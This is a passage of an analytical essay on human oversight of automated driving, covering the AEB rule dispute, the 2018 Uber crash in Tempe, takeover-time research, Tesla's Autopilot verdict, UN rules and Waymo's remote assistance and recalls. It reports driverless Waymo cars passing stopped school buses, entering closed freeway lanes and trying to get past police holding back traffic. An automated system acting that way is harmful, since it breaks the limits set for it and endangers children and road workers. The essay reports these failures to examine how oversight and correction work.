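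The standard also forbids a control whose only purpose is to switch AEB off, though it lets the system deactivate itself in certain situations. An off switch would leave some drivers without protection for entire journeys. Uber had disabled the factory-fitted braking on the test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. But fighter pilots could switch Auto GCAS off, which is partly why its designers worked hard to avoid false alarms. Carmakers face less of this pressure when drivers have no off switch, and they must rely on complaints to learn that a system is annoying.

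### The dispute over the deadline

In June 2024, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. It argued that only one of the model year 2023 cars in NHTSA's research avoided contact at every speed in every scenario, and that even this car failed some runs of the hardest test. Manufacturers wanted NHTSA to tolerate contact at up to 10 km/h and to allow repeated attempts, for example by requiring five passes out of seven. They also wanted permission to fit an off switch.

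Their best technical argument concerned timing. In NHTSA's own research on three cars at 16 to 40 km/h, the moment the brakes came on varied by at least 0.15 seconds. If a car travelling at 40 km/h is set to stop just short of an obstacle but brakes 0.15 seconds late, it hits the obstacle at nearly 19 km/h. A manufacturer that must pass on every attempt will need a margin, and the obvious way to get one is to brake earlier, which causes more false activations.

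NHTSA (2024) rejected all of these requests that November. It replied that the rule does not prescribe when the brakes should come on, and that manufacturers are responsible for controlling the variation between cars. The car that had met the requirements cost less than the market average and was not designed to meet them. In IIHS tests at 70 km/h, the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target on every run rose from 10% to 56% between model years 2023 and 2024. This is good evidence that carmakers could make progress by 2029, but the standard's top test speed is 100 km/h, from which a car needs about twice as much road to stop as it does from 70 km/h.

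In January 2025 the Alliance sued to block the rule, which it called "practically impossible with available technology" (Insurance Journal, 2025). The next month the court put the case on hold at the government's request while the new administration reviewed the rule (National Law Review).

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and the one for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests of model year 2025 cars, which had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. It gives no figures, so readers cannot tell whether most cars narrowly missed the standard or fell far short. According to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*, the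 agency had already announced its plan for a two-year delay in September 2025, so the test results may have supported the decision rather than prompted it.

NHTSA says it is worried that manufacturers could be unable to certify some vehicles in 2029 and have to stop selling them. The Alliance welcomed the proposal but wants the requirements themselves changed. Its president, John Bozzella, argued that without substantial changes the standard would make cars brake unpredictably and frustrate their drivers, according to a Reuters story published by Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

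Safety groups consider the delay unnecessary. In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, points out that the industry had more than five years to comply and that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. She finds it odd that the government is delaying the rule while hurrying driverless cars onto the road, since those cars also depend on automatic braking.

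The 90% figure is weaker support than it looks, because a car can have AEB without meeting the standard. Consumer Reports' *NHTSA Protects Consumer Safety, Leaves Strong Automatic Emergency Braking Rule Intact* defended the original rule in 2024 but acknowledged that many systems were unreliable at higher speeds or failed to protect pedestrians at night. Consumer Reports saw this as the reason to have a demanding standard, while NHTSA now uses much the same weakness as a reason to wait. Consumer Reports has the better argument if carmakers will improve the systems in time only under a deadline, but NHTSA's is stronger if they would meet the deadline by making cars brake too readily.

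Deciding between them requires data on how often current cars brake falsely and how much more often they would if tuned to pass, but nobody has published those data. NHTSA's proposal requests information on false braking and its dangers, with comments due within 60 days of publication in the Federal Register. Some outlets, including FenderBender in *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, have reported the new date as final, but the 2029 deadline remains in force unless NHTSA adopts the change.

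## Drivers who supervise automated driving

Automatic emergency braking intervenes for a few seconds while a person drives. In supervised automated driving, which the industry calls Level 2 automation, the machine steers, accelerates and brakes for the whole trip, and the person watches the road to catch its errors. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. At both levels the driver is on the loop, because the car acts without waiting for anyone's approval.

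### Tempe, 18 March 2018

At 9:58 p.m., a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. One Uber employee was in the driver's seat to supervise. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the employee.

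| Seconds to impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down at the centre console, where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian about 107 metres ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, not moving | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle travelling along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | |
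| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle travelling along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around; holds off braking for one second | |
| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Impact at 63 km/h | |

The software detected the pedestrian early but did not identify that she was crossing the road. It predicted an object's path partly from the object's earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. After each reclassification, it treated her as a new, stationary object. When it kept a classification long enough to predict a path, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although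 Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

Uber's engineers built in the one-second delay because they worried about false alarms. It applied whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the software rechecked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the software did not alert her to do so. If the permitted braking still could not prevent the crash, the software did not brake hard to make it less severe.

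A rough calculation suggests that removing the delay would have changed little by itself. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 70 km/h. If it had started braking at once, within Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up, it would still have hit her at more than 50 km/h. With the looser limit that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at just under 40 km/h. The bigger failure was that the software took 4.4 seconds to recognise that she was in the way.

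The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved her. Uber disabled it in self-driving mode because the two systems used the same radar frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds, which avoided the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but when a British research centre re-created the crash on a track with a dummy, the Volvo also either stopped in time or slowed down significantly.

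### What an attentive operator could have caught

The street lights were bright enough for the operator to see the pedestrian. The NTSB reasoned that even an attentive driver might not have looked in the right place until the car came out of a bend, 3.9 seconds before impact. The driver would then have had 1.9 seconds to begin full braking. This estimate is cautious because it subtracts the whole 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop, during which a braking car covers only half the distance it would at full speed. A driver could have started braking nearly a second later and still stopped before reaching the pedestrian.

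An attentive operator could therefore probably have prevented the death. She only needed to see a person in the road and brake, without knowing how the software had classified the pedestrian. The car's alarm sounded a fifth of a second before impact, too late for anyone relying on it to prevent the death.

Seeing the hazard is only part of a supervisor's job. An ordinary driver who sees a pedestrian brakes, while a supervisor must also judge whether the car is about to brake by itself. Uber expected its operators to intervene in this way only when a collision was truly imminent. Suppose the car normally slows for obstacles at a rate $a_c$, and the operator can brake at a harder rate $a_h$. At speed $v$, the time between the moment when the car should have started braking and the operator's last chance to stop is

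$$\Delta t = \frac{v}{2}\left(\frac{1}{a_c}-\frac{1}{a_h}\right)$$

If the Uber car, travelling at 71 km/h, normally brakes at a gentle 3 m/s², an operator who can brake at 9 m/s² has 2.2 seconds between when the car should start braking and the last moment to brake in time. That falls to 0.9 seconds if the car normally brakes at 5 m/s², and to 0.3 seconds at 7 m/s². An operator who waits for proof that the automation has failed may have no time left to act. The safe course is to take over before knowing whether it is necessary, so the operator will often take over unnecessarily.

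### How long taking over takes

In a typical takeover experiment, the participant sits in a driving simulator and reads or plays a game while the automation drives. An alarm then signals the participant to take over, perhaps because a crashed car is blocking the lane. A computer records how long the participant takes to brake, steer or press a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which gave 520 average takeover times. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

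They also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment. The figures for closed eyes and alert type each come from five or fewer studies.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone or tablet | 1.33 s slower |
| Doing a visual task with the hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| Having the eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Having a longer time budget | 1.35 s slower |
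| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 s faster |
| Alert by sound or vibration instead of by sight alone | 1.41 s faster |

Drivers take longer when they are given more time, so these times reflect motivation as well as ability. The 19.79-second average came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown. In the most urgent scenarios, the average was 2.25 seconds.

Real drivers could well be slower. Participants in a takeover experiment have reason to expect an event, and many had practice because most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly. Averages also don't show how slow the slowest drivers were, and those drivers are the most likely to crash. But the biggest limitation is that 486 of the 520 averages come from conditions in which the car alerted the driver to take over. The experiments therefore mostly concern failures that the car detects in advance, unlike the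 failure in Tempe, which the software detected too late.

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles and distinguished between readiness to move and conscious control. Drivers take about the same time to put their hands back on the wheel in any situation, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. Liang et al. therefore measure takeover time up to the first deliberate action, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

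Even a deliberate action doesn't prove that the driver understands the traffic. In one experiment in the review, drivers who had seven seconds to take over did so after 2.9 seconds on average but still understood the situation poorly. Drivers given less time tend to take over faster and drive worse, so a quick response may be a sign of panic. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the 129-study analysis measured only how quickly drivers took over, not how well.

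Liang and colleagues compared the time budgets that researchers recommended with the takeover times they had measured, and found that drivers needed an average of 2.65 seconds to take over and another 6 seconds as a buffer. The total of nearly nine seconds is about twice the longest time that the NTSB thought an attentive operator would have had in Tempe. Very long budgets don't work well either, because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* cites takeover times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for drivers who are in no hurry. Liang and colleagues would like cars to adjust the budget to the driver, but a car would have to predict how fast its driver will respond and detect well in advance that it will need help.

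### Why attention declines, and whether cameras can restore it

The operator of the Uber car looked down for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. On her first lap of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout. She had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode.

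This was deliberate distraction, but the NTSB also calls it a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor a reliable machine less closely than it needs. Research in settings from air traffic control to industrial plants has found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. A driver would quickly learn to keep watching a car that failed every few minutes, but if the car fails once a year, the driver can look away thousands of times without consequence, and looking away will seem safer each time.

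If drivers pay less attention as the software improves, they can cancel out the benefit. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 kilometres and its driver misses 1% of these errors, causing one crash every 100,000 kilometres. If engineers make the errors ten times rarer but the driver relaxes and misses 10% of them, the crash rate stays the same.

Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, argue that inattention is not purely a choice. A person with nothing to do but watch becomes less aware of the situation and less able to act, even when trying to do the job properly. If so, instructions to stay alert will not be enough. Uber, for example, told its operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and banned phones.

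Uber also had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Over 11 months they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, sacked nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. The company had also removed the second employee from each car about five months earlier. That employee's job was to log events on a laptop, but they could also watch the road, and their presence would have made it harder for the operator to watch television.

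After the crash, Uber brought back the second employee and installed a camera system that alerts operators when they look away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. In Tempe, the alert alone might barely have been enough. If it had sounded three seconds into the operator's last long look at the console, she would have had about three seconds before impact, and braking would have taken roughly one of them. The system's main value is as a deterrent. The operator had looked down for at least three seconds seven times in the three minutes before the crash, and reporting each look to a supervisor would probably have ended the habit long before that night.

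Cameras can detect where drivers are looking but not whether they are thinking about the road. Liang and colleagues rate visual attention as a strong predictor of slow responses, although cameras can fail to measure it in poor light or when their view is blocked. They consider measures of a driver's mental state, such as heart rate, promising but prone to interference. Driver monitoring therefore works well against phone use but much less well against daydreaming.

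Regulators are nonetheless adopting rules on driver monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* reports that the UN's World Forum for vehicle rules voted unanimously for a regulation on systems that detect fatigue and warn the driver. The forum's March 2026 agenda, published on EUR-Lex, also included a proposed regulation on distraction warnings.

### Who takes the blame

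After such a failure, the person nearest the controls can take the blame for a system they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this, because the person protects the technology and the company behind it from blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside from the force of a crash.

The Tempe crash fits this description in part. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB, which does not determine legal liability, also listed her failure to watch the road first in its statement of probable cause. But it went on to list Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its failure to address their complacency, as well as the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight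 of testing.

The operator had more control than the people in the purest version of Elish's idea, since she could have looked up at any time. Calvert and colleagues object that the law and the manufacturers hold drivers responsible for a task that people cannot do reliably. They doubt that the tracing condition is met, because drivers may not appreciate how badly they will perform as monitors. These points can both be true, since almost anyone can watch the road for the next ten seconds but very few can do it for a whole shift in which nothing happens. Streaming a show goes well beyond an involuntary lapse, though, so Tempe is a poor case for excusing the operator altogether.

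The Uber crash shows why retrospective control should extend beyond the operator, since none of the fixes Uber made afterwards depended on a more attentive operator. Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without a delay. It also left the Volvo's own emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian.

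In August 2025, by contrast, a federal jury in a civil case found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash and the driver responsible for the rest. The driver, George McGee, was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. When he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, his Model S went through an intersection at about 100 km/h and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and injured Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with the plaintiffs, according to CBT News. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

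Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", as quoted by Carscoops. Tesla's strongest point was that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence more than supported it.

Tesla appealed, and business groups filed briefs supporting it in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) summarises its objection that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that are not industry standard. WLF's *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) opposes the punitive damages, arguing that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

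The jury put most of the blame on the driver, as Elish would predict, but not all of it. The punitive damages are the part of the verdict most likely to influence how carmakers design these systems, and also the part challenged most heavily on appeal. The lawsuit has been a very slow form of retrospective control. The verdict, the first by a federal jury over a fatal accident involving Autopilot, came more than six years after the crash.

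### What UN rules require of the driver

UN Regulation 157 covers lane-keeping systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel and their eyes off the road. When such a system signals the driver to take over, it must normally keep driving for at least 10 seconds before it starts to stop the car. That is slightly longer than the roughly nine seconds that the takeover experiments suggest. It is too short for the slowest drivers, but if they don't respond in time the car stops, which is usually much better than a crash.

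Drivers who use assistance systems under the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) get no such grace period, because they are supposed to supervise all the time. When the regulation took effect in September 2024, it did not allow the car to start a manoeuvre such as overtaking on its own. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, a 2025 amendment deleted the references to such manoeuvres to prevent misunderstanding, since nobody had yet formally proposed approving them.

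In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed draft rules that would let a car start manoeuvres without the driver's confirmation. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) explains that the rules would permit these manoeuvres with hands off the wheel on motorways and with hands on the wheel on all roads, including city streets. The working party sent the draft to the World Forum for a vote in June. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway recorded a reservation that the changes might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

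If a car can overtake without the driver's confirmation, a moment's inattention means that it pulls out with nobody checking, rather than just staying behind the vehicle in front. The driver is still liable for the result. Origo, a Hungarian news site, cites experts who think it unrealistic to expect a passive observer to take over in a fraction of a second and decide faster than the automated system in an emergency. ETSC, a European road safety group, calls the technology risky for similar reasons.

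In June 2026 the World Forum adopted global rules for systems that do all of the driving. According to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads that these systems perform at least as well as a competent human driver. In its response, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, insists that responsibility should not pass to the user while such a system is driving. It also warns regulators not to underestimate how much they ask of people who have to supervise one.

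## Waymo: remote assistance and correction after the fact

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. If one is about to hit a pedestrian, the software steers and brakes by itself, with no operator in the car to take over. Remote staff can answer queries from the software while the car is on the road. After something goes wrong, engineers and regulators study what happened and then change or restrict the software.

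### Who decides what

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Interiano (2026) replied for the driverless lorry company Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writing that its remote staff can only advise and that a lorry pulls over if nobody answers. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described a similar arrangement in the company's letter of 17 February. In what Waymo calls *remote assistance*, a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice, and the car keeps driving itself.

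When the software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a pool of agents, and one certified for that kind of question takes it. The agent might check whether the car is empty or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and usually resolves the question before anyone replies. It can also reject the advice. McNamara gives the example of a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

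Waymo's remote assistance reverses the roles in TCAS, with a person advising and a machine acting. The agents aren't really on the loop either, since they don't watch the cars and can't brake them. The closest thing to direct control is a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a car stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. Waymo had never used it outside training.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars making over 400,000 trips a week. Roughly half of the agents were in the United States and half in the Philippines. Each agent therefore covered about 43 cars, too many to supervise continuously even if a good part of the fleet were parked. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds between a car and a centre abroad.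 Waymo compares this delay to the blink of an eye. The agent also has to read the question, look at the scene and reply, so the average response takes "a matter of seconds". McNamara says the company did not design remote assistance for avoiding collisions in real time.

How much the cars depend on these answers is unknown. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in. Waymo treats the figure as a trade secret, so nobody outside the company can work out how often an agent gives a wrong answer.

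### Santa Monica and Austin, January 2026

On the morning of 23 January, a nine-year-old girl got out of the last of five cars queuing near a school in Santa Monica, California. She hurried into the road between that car and the large SUV in front of it. An empty Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h). According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car braked, struck her with its front right corner and stopped almost at once. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, became involved only after the collision, calling the emergency services and later giving the car directions to move to the side of the road.

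Waymo said the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit the child. If it braked at 8 m/s², it started braking about 3 metres from her, 0.6 seconds before impact. A signal to Michigan and back would have taken half of that time, leaving an agent 0.3 seconds to notice her, understand the danger and respond.

Eleven days earlier, in Austin, Texas, another empty Waymo had come upon a school bus that was picking up children on the opposite side of an undivided road. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. The Waymo was the first vehicle to do so. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went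 past before an agent, also in Novi, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Nobody was hurt.

Nobody could have helped in time in Santa Monica, but the car in Austin was already stopped and could have stayed there until the bus left. The remote assistant had enough time to make the right decision but made the wrong one, which made the outcome worse.

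The NTSB's preliminary report did not explain the agent's wrong answer. Markey's staff ask whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither seems a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, and the bus was already showing its signals when the car stopped, so a delay of a fraction of a second should not have hidden them.

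Markey's staff also think the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. They have a point, although Waymo's most specific promise concerns suggested paths, which the car can check against its sensor data. A factual answer is harder to check. The software presumably sent the question because it could not determine whether the signals were on, so it had little basis for rejecting the reply. Waymo could instead require more evidence for driving on than for staying put, for example by having a second agent confirm the answer, since waiting a few more seconds behind a bus does almost no harm.

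### What a competent driver would have done

After a crash like the one in Santa Monica, reviewers want to know whether a good human driver would have avoided it. They usually reconstruct the scene, simulate a human driver in place of the automated one, and compare the results. Waymo did this and said that a fully attentive human would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. In a statement quoted by Education Week (2026), it presented its car's lower impact speed as proof of its system's "material safety benefit."

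The result depends heavily on when the simulated driver starts to brake. A child who steps out from behind an SUV becomes visible gradually, and an attentive driver needs a moment to realise that the child will keep going.

The active inference model from researchers at TU Delft and Waymo, mentioned earlier in relation to brake response times, simulates that moment. The simulated driver has uncertain beliefs about what other road users will do and updates them as the scene changes. It predicts where each possible manoeuvre would lead and favours those that make progress without a collision. As evidence builds that carrying on will end badly, it switches to braking or steering.

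The researchers compared the model with published response times and with people in a driving simulator. It reproduced when drivers reacted and which manoeuvre they chose in two situations: when the car ahead brakes and when an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane. These are good tests of a general theory of driving, but neither involves a child appearing from between stopped cars, so a reviewer who applied the model to the Santa Monica case would be using it outside the conditions in which it was tested.

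Small errors would matter there. With braking at 8 m/s², a car that starts to brake 0.26 seconds earlier hits the girl at 6 mph instead of 14 mph. If the simulated driver were another 0.15 seconds slower, it would hit her at the full 17 mph.

The comparison also seems to assume that the human driver would have been going as fast as the Waymo. A careful driver passing a queue of cars outside a school might have been going slower. If the Waymo had been doing 15 mph and had braked equally hard from the same spot, it would have stopped just short of her. The speed limit where she was hit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone ended about 12 metres before that point. So the car may have been going too fast, even if Waymo is right that it braked sooner than a person would have.

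NHTSA's inquiry deals with this second question. Education Week reports that the agency will examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, especially when children are arriving or leaving.

### School buses: a fix and what came after it

The wrong answer in Austin came eight weeks after Waymo had finished installing a fix for how its cars behaved around school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the regulator, NHTSA, describes the fault. The cars' software already included a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' behaviour. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way.

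| Date | Step | Days since first known case |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A Waymo slows for a school bus, then passes it | 0 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an inquiry | 25 |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix without waiting for its next regular release | 38 |
| 17 November | The fix is on every affected car | 56 |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles | 79 |
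| 12 January 2026 | The agent answers "No" in Austin | 112 |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the recall worked | 410 |

NHTSA's inquiry began with a single media report about an incident in Atlanta, also on 22 September. A Waymo had stopped at a side street and then driven around the front of a bus, close to children getting off. NHTSA reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that a fleet covering two million miles a week had probably done this before. Waymo later connected the fault with 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November.

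Waymo found the cause in October and, once the fix was ready, updated every car in 12 days, faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 human drivers. But the cars stayed on the road while Waymo worked on the fix. The Austin school district, which had documented 19 violations, asked the company to stop driving during the hours when children board and leave buses. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in a 24 November email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had done so or planned to. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, reports that Waymo refused the district's request and points out that it could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

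Pausing at those hours would have been the fastest correction available, because it requires no diagnosis. Waymo's faulty release had put the same mistake into the whole fleet, so one decision by the company could have kept those cars away from the buses. Waymo could reply that people constantly break this law too. Its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on a recall, and in Austin five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo. But those five drivers acted separately, and no single person could have prevented all of their mistakes.

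The recall put the defect on the public record with a completion date that others could check. It changed nothing in the cars, which had all had the fix for 23 days. The violations continued. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reports that the Austin district recorded five in November, some of which may have preceded the fix, and another on 1 December. The district reported two more on 12 and 14 January, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes one on 25 March.

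In November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. But the period after the fix was 50 weeks, compared with only eight weeks between the first known case and the completion of the fix. If half the incidents had fallen in each period, the weekly rate would have dropped by 84%. Schools were closed for some of those 50 weeks, which would make the true improvement smaller, but the fleet was also driving more miles, which would make it larger. The numbers that would settle this aren't public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) found that the total is hidden in the agency's filing.

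Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Citations are a weak measure, because a car can pass a bus without getting one, as happened in the first case on Waymo's list.

The software fix alone also could not have prevented the Austin case of 12 January. It addressed cases where a car moved off to avoid blocking a bus, but this car moved off after a person told it that the signals were inactive. The two failures look the same to a bystander. A reviewer who checks only whether the company has repaired the original cause would miss the second cause. The recall query came 298 days after the Austin incident.

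### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo restricted its cars more quickly on freeways, but the problem recurred. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account up to July. The later dates come from the press and California's regulator.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since first known case |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | A car drives past closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix; five more do so on 19 April | 0 |
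| 20 April | Waymo starts reviewing the cases, and limits freeway driving until it has put interim measures in place | 9 |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | 37 |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again | 38 |
| 25 June | Cars begin to return to freeways | 75 |
| 29 June | New software is on every driverless car | 79 |
| 2 July | Waymo files a recall covering 3,871 vehicles | 82 |
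| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents | 173 to 209 |
| 9 November | Three more incidents | 212 |
| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymos from its freeways | 214 |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall covering 4,488 vehicles | 222 |

The cars had either failed to recognise the construction zones or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The June software was supposed to recognise the zones better, rank them above those other hazards and slow the car down when it might be in one. A review of these failures also led Waymo to give remote staff more ways to help a car in real time after it had entered a closed lane.

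On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, in San Francisco, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. The officers had no contact with the company and had to block the car with their own vehicles, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo then changed where its cars could operate, to keep them away from closures. Three days later three more drove into coned-off lanes, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

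California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued its order on 11 November, six days after the Burlingame incident. The department called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the order stays in force until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The department could act without knowing what was wrong with the software, because it could see that the earlier repair had failed.

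The order also let Waymo keep operating on ordinary streets, because rules that the DMV adopted in April 2026 allow it to restrict part of a driverless service. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) notes that the company suspended its freeway service in other states as well. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the second closed-lane recall on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, so keeping the cars off freeways was the only protection in place.

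Waymo says none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury. Eleven incidents in six weeks is also few for a company making half a million trips a week, though most of those trips probably didn't use a freeway. The case for the ban is based on the harm that could have happened, since each car was driving where road workers had reason to expect no traffic.

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, over how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash that prompted it. On 8 May, a car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but rolled forward into a collision after passing traffic hid the officer from its sensors. The fault resembles the one in Uber's software, which discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November,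 182 days after the crash, which was more than three times as long as the school-bus fix took, even though this fault had already caused a collision.

### What the crash record covers

Waymo's main defence is its overall safety. McNamara told Markey that in the first 127 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas.

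Waymo calculates such figures by dividing the number of crashes it has to report to NHTSA, including those that were somebody else's fault, by the miles its cars have driven. It compares the result with a human rate based on police crash records and traffic estimates for the same cities. The human rate is weighted towards the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, because a busy city centre has more crashes per mile than a quiet suburb. The human rate for minor collisions is uncertain because many go unreported, but police rarely miss a serious injury. The 90% figure is therefore one of the more reliable comparisons, even though Waymo calculated it itself. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data itself and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it put more cars on the road.

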